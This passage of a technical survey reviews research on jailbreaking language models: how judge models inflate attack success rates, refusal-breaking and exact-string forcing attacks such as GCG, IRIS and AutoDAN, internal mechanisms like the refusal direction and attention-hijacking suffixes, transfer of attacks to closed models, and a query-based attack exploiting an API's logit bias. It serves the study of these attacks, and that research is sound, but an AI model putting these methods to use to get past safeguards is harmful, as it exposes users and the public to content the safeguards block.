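Judge models miss many of these failures. Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts of three popular judges with their own hand labels and found that the judges overstated success rates by up to 30 percentage points. On Gemma-2, the true rate was about 10%, but the reported rate reached nearly 40%. The errors came from incomplete and off-topic replies, never from outright refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with replies from older models, which mostly either refused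 or complied.

The measured success rate of an attack can therefore depend heavily on the judge. Huang and colleagues scored all replies with both GPTFuzzer, a classifier that sees only the reply, and HarmBench's judge, which also sees the prompt. For LLM-Adaptive on Llama-3-8B, with HarmBench requests, the success rate was 37% under GPTFuzzer and 7% under the HarmBench judge. Xu and colleagues reported 97% for the same attack, model and benchmark. The 100-step limit probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but it can't explain the gap between the two judges, which scored the same replies.

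An attack that optimises a judge's score can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues used GPTFuzzer as the judge during the search and the HarmBench judge as an independent check. On Llama-3 with AdvBench requests, their attack beat GCG by 39 points when scored by GPTFuzzer and by 27 when scored by the HarmBench judge. The REINFORCE study used the same judge both to guide its GCG attacks and to score them. The researchers saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies, but an independent judge would have been a stronger test.

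GCG's reported success rate on Llama-2 depends heavily on the standard for judging success. Zou and colleagues reported 56%, the REINFORCE study 32%, and Zhu and colleagues about 10%. Judging doesn't account for the whole spread, because the requests also differed, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose severe ones.

The table compares the two types of attack:

| | Exact-string forcing | Refusal-breaking |
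|---|---|---|
| Size of the success set | One string | Every compliant reply, usually far too many to list |
| What the model contributes | None of the target's content, unless it has memorised the string | The content of the answer, often after a forced opening |
| How researchers check success | They compare the output with the target, token by token | A person or a judge model decides whether the reply complies |
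| What failure means | No prompt works, or the search missed one that does | The same two possibilities, or the model produced the opening but no useful answer, or it lacked the necessary knowledge |

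## What happens inside the model in each kind of attack

Researchers understand refusal-breaking attacks much better than exact-string forcing. For refusal-breaking attacks, they have found which part of a reply alignment training affects most, identified patterns of internal activity that control refusal, and disabled parts of the network to see which attacks stop working. For exact-string forcing, most of the evidence comes from reading the successful prompts and the text the model writes after the target string.

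### How far into a reply alignment reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply an aligned model differs from the base model it was trained from. They used 330 harmful instructions, and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such instructions wrote a harmful answer to each. They then gave each instruction and its answer to both the aligned and base models and compared their next-token probabilities at each position in the answer.

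Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the aligned model gives a token the probability p and the base model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is

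0.99 × ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.91

If the two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to some token later in the answer, the divergence there is only about 0.02.

For both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where "shallow" refers to positions in the reply, not to layers of the network or the number of weights that changed.

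Alignment training can prevent most harmful answers by changing only the opening, because a reply that starts with a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. If a model almost always opens with a refusal, later training on its own replies rarely corrects what it would write after a harmful opening.

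To find out whether deeper alignment would resist attacks better, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 unusual examples. Each contained a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The training also included harmless instructions with the model's original replies, to preserve its normal behaviour. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful under attack:

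| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer written into the reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens written into the reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the researchers' own test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the researchers' own test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence at later positions rose as intended, and the model's general usefulness fell only slightly. Its answers won 49.5% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

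The extra training almost completely stopped the attack that writes an opening into the reply from working, but GCG still succeeded nearly one time in five. One possible reason is that GCG's suffix stays in the model's input and can keep influencing the rest of the reply, whereas a written-in opening supplies only the first words.

The first few tokens also matter when an attacker retrains the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates to the weights, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. When they penalised changes at the first five tokens much more heavily than at later ones, the rate after a full run of the same training was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

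How far into a reply alignment extends depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard preference training and 9.0 with a method that introduces the examples in stages.

A model's internal state can also indicate that a reply is harmful even when the reply has gone on so long that the model no longer stops. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally start the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the network's internal state at those tokens. A simple classifier could tell harmful text from harmless text more easily when the tokens came further into the reply. The reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The network therefore has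 information it could use to stop, but ordinary alignment training doesn't reliably make it use that information.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token position. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these vectors separately for harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector r, the refusal direction.

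To remove this direction from an activation x, the researchers subtract the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and the dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends in that direction. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

Chat models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues tested. When the researchers removed a single direction from the models' activations at every layer and position, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the same direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers concluded that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

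Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that this is too simple. They used gradient descent, rather than comparing averages, to search for directions that control refusal in both ways while affecting harmless requests as little as possible. They found cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

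Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction in early layers, a second one perpendicular to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that stay equally strong when another is removed, and found several. Removing four or more of these together from Gemma 2 2B prevented refusals more often than removing the direction computed from averages. Refusal in this model seems to rely on several partly separate mechanisms, even though disabling one of them is often enough to get an answer.

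An attacker can weaken at least one of these independent directions with ordinary tokens. Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards a suffix for weakening the direction. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced its strength and overcame refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction inside the network. A prompt can therefore produce the same kind of change as direct interference, though suffixes found with the usual loss may not work this way.

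*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, of tasks the model can't do, and of requests that are too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. The different kinds of refusal shared a core set of internal features, while other features shaped the style of each kind.

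Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in 2025, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

### How a suffix captures attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how GCG's suffixes influence the reply. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the change of speaker. The suffix comes just before these tokens, and the network computes the first word of the reply from the last of them.

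The researchers made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model, and selected 1,000 successful attacks. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the tokens marking the change of speaker, so that no information could pass directly between them, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's connections to other parts of the text had much less effect.

Most suffixes seem to need the connection for more than producing an opening like "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves and blocked the connection again, and for most suffixes more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Many suffixes also made a written-in opening more effective than a meaningless suffix did. GCG's loss rewards only the opening, but the suffixes it finds often also help the model continue with a harmful answer.

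The researchers also tested whether the activity at these few tokens is enough to make an attack succeed. For 300 failed attacks, they replaced the attention output at those tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompt hadn't changed.

To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output at a position is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it and the token itself. They define the dominance of any group of tokens as

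dominance = (contribution of the group · total output) / (length of the total output)²

The dominance scores of all the groups add to 1. For example, suppose the total output is (4, 3), of which the suffix contributes (4, 2) and the harmful request (0, 1). The suffix then has a dominance of 22/25 = 0.88 and the request has 3/25 = 0.12.

GCG's suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including handwritten attacks. In some layers they accounted for almost all of the attention output, and the request's contribution nearly disappeared. This may explain why attacks weaken the refusal direction. If little information about the request reaches the position where the reply begins, there is less there to trigger a refusal.

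Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern held among attacks that ended in refusal, so it wasn't just a side effect of success. In another test, the researchers took the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the tokens before the reply and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, to 16% on Qwen2.5 and to 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks dropped by about two percentage points or less.

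These experiments are better evidence about mechanism than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the network and observed the effect. But the detailed analysis covers one model with about two billion parameters, and every attack paired the suffix with a harmful request. In the exact-string test by Zou and colleagues, the 20 optimised tokens were the whole user message, so there was no request for them to displace, and high dominance would mean something different.

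### Compliance and the ability to answer

A model that has stopped refusing still has to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights that models use to do this. They collected harmful answers from versions of each model that no longer refused and calculated the loss of each answer, using the same formula as the token-forcing loss. They then took the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, whereas GCG takes it with respect to the prompt.

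They gave each weight the score

score = weight × gradient of the loss

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers. The researchers set these to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

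After the pruning, harmful output fell sharply under most of the attacks tested. The GCG test used a single suffix, optimised on 25 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried on others. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (a fully harmful and specific answer). The average score fell from 0.281 to 0.002.

That result has several possible explanations. Orgad and colleagues don't say whether they optimised a new suffix for the pruned model, and an old suffix might fail because the weights had changed. The pruned models also refused more requests, including some harmless questions about personal finance, so stronger refusal could explain part of the drop. The Qwen models don't provide a second GCG case for comparison, because GCG made them give compliant answers about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, even before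 the pruning.

Other tests in the study more clearly separate the ability to answer from refusal. When the researchers disabled refusal and wrote the start of a harmful answer, the pruned models often produced broken or repetitive text instead of usable instructions. These models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, although the researchers sometimes had to write the start of the reply to get past a refusal.

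The weights also seem to support many kinds of harmful answer. Pruning weights identified only from malware requests greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Pruning the next-ranked weights, or a random set of similar size, had no such effect.

The pruned models lost much of their ability to write harmful answers but kept much of the knowledge behind them. Retraining on just 30 harmful examples largely restored that ability, though some of the new answers imitated the form of harmful instructions without useful content. Pruning also failed to stop one attack on Llama, which fills the prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful questions. With that many exchanges, pruning lowered the average score only from 0.425 to 0.239.

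Alignment training seems to create some of this separation. In models without this training, the researchers couldn't reduce harmful answers as much without damaging general ability. They also followed OLMo-3-7B through successive stages of training, and harmful answers became separable independently of refusal only once developers began training the model to prefer good replies to bad ones. Alignment training can therefore reorganise how a model produces harmful text even if its refusals remain easy to break.

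None of these tests forced a string chosen in advance. A pruned model that can't compose instructions for a crime might still repeat them from the prompt, because copying requires no knowledge of the subject. But the pruned weights raise the probability of harmful text token by token, so removing them could make such text harder to force.

### Patterns in prompts that force exact strings

Geiping and colleagues found that the most common strategy in their successful prompts was to imitate computer code. Prompts that forced LLaMA-2 to swear often contained commands for defining or replacing text, such as "RewriteRule" and "newcommand". The researchers suggest that the model then treats its reply as the output of a program, to which the rules it learned for conversation don't apply.

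Many prompts switched between languages, with keywords in German, Russian or Chinese. Others seemed to confuse the model about who was speaking. Some of these contained fragments resembling the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and some opened brackets or quotation marks without closing them. The model closed them in its reply, as if it were still completing the user's text.

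Prompts for the refund attack also included plain instructions, such as "respond Yes", and the names of invented people who seemed to be giving orders. Glitch tokens appeared repeatedly in attacks on LLaMA-2, but how they help is unclear. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies them by asking a model to repeat a token, spell it or give its length. When asked to repeat a token, a model returns a normal one exactly but often leaves a glitch token out of its answer. Glitch tokens may disturb the model's usual behaviour because training gave them no settled meaning.

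Geiping and colleagues say there is no evidence that any of these strategies is necessary. They forced profanity from LLaMA2-7b-chat with a prompt limited to non-Latin tokens, which ruled out commands like "RewriteRule". In another experiment, they optimised prompts to make the model reveal its system prompt. Removing brackets and programming keywords made this harder but not impossible.

The list also rests on weaker evidence than the work on refusals. Geiping and colleagues inferred the strategies from how the prompts look and how the model replied, and didn't block connections inside the network to see which parts of a prompt mattered. So a fragment that looks like German to a reader may affect the model for an unrelated reason.

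### How a model copies a string

Researchers have closely studied the internal mechanism of only one way to force a string, which is copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "purple teapot" and the model has just written "purple", an induction head makes "teapot" more likely to come next.

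In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head. One copies individual tokens and the other copies whole words or concepts. Tasks that require exact repetition, such as copying nonsense tokens, depend on the token-level heads. When the researchers disabled these heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

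This difference matters more for exact-string forcing than for refusal-breaking, because a paraphrase fails when the attacker needs an exact string, while harmful instructions are just as useful when paraphrased. Disabling the token-level heads should therefore stop attacks that rely on the copying solution but leave many refusal-breaking attacks intact. Feucht and colleagues studied ordinary copying, not optimised attacks, so this is a prediction.

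The attack on hidden system prompts probably relies on copying. One optimised prompt made LLaMA2-7b-chat repeat system prompts that the search had never used, with an average overlap of 90%. The attacker's tokens couldn't have contained these texts, so the model must have taken them from the rest of its input.

Copying doesn't explain every forced string. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) optimised gibberish prompts that made Vicuna-7B write particular sentences, including an encyclopedia sentence about Porrorchis, a genus of worms. The prompt didn't contain that sentence, but it did include "genus", "family" and the fragment "Pororno". Such hints may help a model assemble a sentence from pieces of the prompt and what it learned in training. Neither this nor copying explains how a string of Chinese characters made LLaMA-2 write a web address it had never seen.

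### What the model writes after the target

The token-forcing loss stops at the last token of the target, so an exact-string attack doesn't control what comes next, and the model often returns to its usual behaviour. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, this frequently happened as soon as the model had closed the brackets left open in the prompt.

Sometimes the model followed the forced text with an objection to it. In the profanity example given earlier, a model called Amber-Safe produced the swearing the attacker wanted, followed by "Why are you saying that?" Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes seems to treat the forced words as the user's and respond as it would to an insult. In other cases, it may be commenting on its own reply, which it can't delete.

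Models don't always recover after producing the forced text. The Vicuna model in *Talking Nonsense* continued its forced sentence about worms by saying they are commonly called "stophibian", a made-up name that resembles another fragment of the prompt. When Geiping and colleagues forced LLaMA-2 to say that a character from a television comedy was president of the United States, it then made up more false claims.

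In the most extreme case, a prompt designed to waste computing power made LLaMA-2 write "Hello There" 24 times. The model then drifted into gibberish and kept writing, so its replies averaged 6,019 tokens instead of the usual 128. A forced string can thus push a model so far from normal conversation that it doesn't return to it. These are individual examples, and Geiping and colleagues don't report how often models recover.

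Recovery, which the extra training by Qi and colleagues strengthened, is a better defence against refusal-breaking, where the model has to continue by itself. But it might also make a long harmful string harder to force, because a model that has learned to refuse partway through a harmful text assigns lower probabilities to the later tokens of the target. Qi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether the two attacks use the same machinery

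No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a model's activations under both kinds of attack. The closest is *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which examines how strongly the refusal direction is present when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B receive questions about hazardous knowledge, some of them multiple-choice. Its main claim is in its title. But forcing a single letter from a short list of options is a much weaker test than forcing a sentence an attacker has chosen word for word.

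If the model would otherwise refuse, both attacks must prevent the refusal at the start of the reply. The probabilities of all possible openings add up to 1, so making "Sure" or the first word of a harmful string likely makes "I cannot" unlikely. The suffix may do this the same way in both attacks, by capturing attention and weakening the refusal directions. After the first few tokens, the tasks differ because only an exact-string attack has to determine every remaining token, by copying or some other means.

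Researchers could test this by removing the refusal directions from a model and then searching for prompts that force harmful strings and random strings of the same length. If refusal is a large part of what makes harmful strings hard to force, they should become much easier to force, while the random strings should stay about as hard as before.

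## Whether attacks carry over to other models and other prompts

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still search for a prompt on an open model and try it on the closed one. Whether this works depends largely on how specific the goal is. Attacks that can succeed with any wrong answer, or any compliant one, often transfer, while attacks that need one particular output usually don't. Researchers saw this pattern in image classifiers several years before GCG.

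### Transfer between image classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They chose 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, altered each one to fool a single network, and gave the altered versions to the other four.

The attacks made the other networks give a wrong label 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. When the researchers chose the wrong label in advance, the attacks always worked on the network they were made for, but the other networks gave that label to at most 4% of the pictures.

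To see why, the researchers changed one photograph by different amounts in two directions and mapped the labels that each network gave. All five networks gave the correct label in nearly the same region, but further out their labels differed. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of correct labels, while a targeted attack has to reach a region that may be in a different place for each network.

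Liu and colleagues got more targeted attacks to transfer by attacking four networks at once. They minimised

−log[(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4]

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the four networks give to the target label. The fifth network, which played no part in the search, then gave the attacker's label to between 11% and 46% of the pictures. These attacks changed the pictures about a third more than the earlier ones did, but larger changes alone hadn't helped when the researchers attacked a single network.

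Transfer can fail even between networks that are almost the same. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 101 networks to read handwritten digits, varying only the random starting weights. Attacks made on one network fooled the others 8% of the time on average, and caused the same wrong label 2% of the time. With small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages were 36% and 23%.

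These rates are low partly because Katzir and Elovici used an attack that stops very close to the edge of the region where the first network gives the correct label. The attack therefore fails on another network if that network's edge is slightly further out. Liu and colleagues also found that the smallest changes transferred poorly.

The photograph results also suggest that the number of possible outputs matters. Nearly two thirds of the attacks that fooled a second network made it give the same wrong label as the first. Two networks can easily make the same mistake when there are ten classes, and so only nine wrong labels. This is harder with 1,000 labels, and a language model has far more possible outputs than that.

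Katzir and Elovici then retrained the source network from new starting weights and repeated the attacks on the photographs. Among attacks where at least one version fooled a network, the two versions had the same result only 27% of the time, or 14% if the wrong label also had to match. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a given attack will transfer, and that someone who can't risk failing, such as a person trying to get past face recognition at an airport, wouldn't rely on transfer. Chatbot users can usually try again, so the average success rate matters more for them.

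### Fragile patterns that different networks learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the correct label but that an attacker can change without a person noticing. These patterns come from the data, so different networks learn many of the same ones, and an attack that alters such a pattern can fool all the networks that rely on it. Attacks would hardly ever transfer if each network had only its own random defects.

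They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, such as dogs (y = 1) and cats (y = −1), a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose that a feature averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, and that the attacker can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. Its usefulness is 0.3 without an attack and −0.2 with one, so it then points to the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.8 and −0.8 would still have a usefulness of 0.3 under the same attack.

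To find out how much a network can learn from fragile features alone, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Add the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, to the training set with the label "cat".

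They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels. When they chose the new labels at random, a network got 63.3% of the ten-class photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every picture in a class the same new label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then get nearly every normal photograph wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the tiny changes must have carried information about the classes.

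To link this to transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on the stricter set, which they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. Attacks built against ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. This fits the idea that transfer depends on learning the same fragile patterns, though five designs are a small sample.

Shared patterns don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran designed adversarial changes not to transfer, and that networks trained on them couldn't learn to classify normal images. Such attacks seem to exploit defects of one particular network.

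Fragile patterns may also be more recognisable to people than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained a network on fragile patterns only and tested it on images in which only robust patterns were informative. The network chose among nine kinds of animal and was right 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers suggest that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. The effect is modest, so this is probably true of only some fragile patterns.

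### Choosing a better source network

If targeted attacks fail to transfer because they exploit the quirks of one network, a source network with fewer quirks should help. The same three researchers tested something close to this. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted attacks on a version of ResNet-50 that had been through mild adversarial training, so that it resisted very small changes. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a randomly chosen wrong label and tried the finished attacks on ordinary networks:

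| Network attacked | Success with an ordinary source | Success with a slightly robust source |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% |

The attacks transferred between quite different kinds of network. ViT and CLIP are transformers, whereas ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes images through small local filters. Attacks built on much more robust source models transferred less well, perhaps because those models don't use the fragile patterns that ordinary networks depend on.

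Changing the loss function also improved transfer. With an ordinary source, it raised the success rate on VGG16 from 9.6% to 40.0%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect the attack method rather than how little two networks have in common.

Springer and colleagues also altered images so that the source network's second-to-last layer responded as it would to an unrelated picture, then checked whether the same layer in other networks did too. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Using a slightly robust source instead of an ordinary one raised the similarity from 0.33 to 0.53 for VGG16 and from 0.07 to 0.20 for ViT.

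The researchers conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a small number of especially vulnerable features. This narrows the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Networks learn some of the same fragile patterns, but an attack on one ordinary network can also lower its loss in ways that have no effect on other networks.

### Refusal-breaking suffixes

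In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open Vicuna models and used them to get past refusals in commercial systems. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reports that these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks might work on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, since the success rate was higher on Bard.

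Zou and colleagues optimised each of these suffixes on many requests at once. But *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that a suffix made for one request and one model can be just as general. They ran GCG separately on 50 harmful requests and then tried every suffix with every request. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on the requests they were made for 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

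Fewer than one suffix in ten was this general. The researchers also chose the best suffix using the same requests they scored it on, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. But suffixes did better on average across all the requests than on the ones they were made for, which is another sign that GCG's searches often end at poor solutions.

The researchers suspected that the general suffixes work by switching off refusal itself, and designed an attack called IRIS to do this deliberately. Its loss is

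0.25 × token-forcing loss + 0.75 × sum of (r̂ · h)²

where r̂ is the refusal direction and h stands for the model's activations at the last token of the input, with one term for each point in the network where the researchers measure them. The second part penalises any activity along the refusal direction. The target is no longer "Sure, here is" but the reply that the model itself gives after the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations. On Llama-3, this raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58%.

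IRIS also works with other search methods. One of them, AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts. The researchers optimised attacks on Llama-3 and tried them on OpenAI's models with 50 requests that the search hadn't used:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% |

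Most of the success on GPT-4o came from the readable prompts, which worked 56% of the time without IRIS. The best gibberish suffix worked 22% of the time. Readable prompts may transfer better because different models interpret ordinary language similarly, but the two search methods also differ in other ways.

IRIS also overcame refusals in models that reason before they answer, with success rates of 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini. One suffix worked on 43% of HarmBench requests to o1-mini, and at least one of 50 suffixes worked on 71%. Trying many suffixes can therefore make up for much of the unreliability that Katzir and Elovici described. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

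### Similar models and shared weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1. They defined an attack's strength as its average score on the source model, and counted the attack as successful on another model if any of that model's ten replies scored at least 0.5.

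The similarity score compares how two models represent the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in a model are its neighbours in that model. The score for a prompt is the number of neighbours found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if a prompt has three neighbours in each model and two of them are the same, its score is 2/4 = 0.5.

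The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then deliberately made models more similar by training one model, the student, on another model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. When Qwen-2.5 14B was trained on Gemma-2 27B's replies, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the model it was trained to imitate. This held for the existing prompts and for new GCG suffixes optimised on the student, even though the student was never trained on the other model's replies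 to harmful requests.

Angell and colleagues conclude that attacks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not just a failure of safety training to cover unusual inputs. The training experiment supports this better than a correlation would, but it changed the student's writing style as well as its representations, making both more like the other model's. The researchers then optimised the new suffixes to produce the student's own harmful replies, so the suffixes might transfer partly because those replies had become more natural for the other model. That can't explain the improvement with the existing prompts, which the researchers didn't optimise.

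Transfer is still unreliable. Angell and colleagues describe it as inconsistent, especially against models with extensive safety training, and cite two negative results from 2024. One is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy. The other is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, in which Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would break refusals across several such models. Images are easier to optimise than text, but they don't necessarily transfer easily.

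### Exact strings

Exact-string attacks transferred far worse than refusal-breaking ones when Hayase and colleagues tested them. They used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made Vicuna-7B output harmful strings from AdvBench, then gave those prompts to Vicuna-13B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They also tested prompts found for Vicuna-13B on Vicuna-7B. The success rate was zero in all four cases, including the two between Vicuna models.

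A transferred prompt can strongly affect a second model and still fail to make it produce the exact target string. If each token of a 16-token target independently has a 70% chance of being the second model's first choice, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.7^16, or about 0.3%. At the same per-token rate, a refusal-breaking attack that needs only the first two tokens of an opening to be right would have a 49% chance of success.

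Hayase and colleagues therefore attacked the closed model directly. Only the gradient step of GCG requires access to the weights, so the researchers replaced that step with an open model:

1. Keep a list of the 128 best prompts found so far.
2. Take the best one and create 8,192 variants that each change one token.
3. Use an open model, Mistral 7B, to estimate the loss for each variant, and keep the best 32.
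4. Get the actual losses of these 32 from the closed model, and replace the worst prompts on the list with any that beat them.

The closed model was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. OpenAI's service reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise any token's score. The researchers raised the score of the token they wanted until it appeared among the five, and then worked out its original probability:

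original probability = q / [B × (1 − q) + q]

Here q is the reported probability, and B is e raised to the amount added to the score. If B is 1,000 and q is 0.5, the original probability is 0.5/500.5, or about 0.001. In March 2024 OpenAI stopped letting these adjustments affect the reported list, which left only a more expensive method.

With a limit of 20 cents per string, the attack forced 86% of 574 harmful strings. It succeeded on 97.9% of strings no longer than the 20-token prompt but on far fewer of the longer ones. The researchers then tried 40-token prompts on the 39 longer strings that had failed, and forced all of them at an average cost of 41 cents. OpenAI's service doesn't always give the same output for the same prompt. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks, about 90% worked again.

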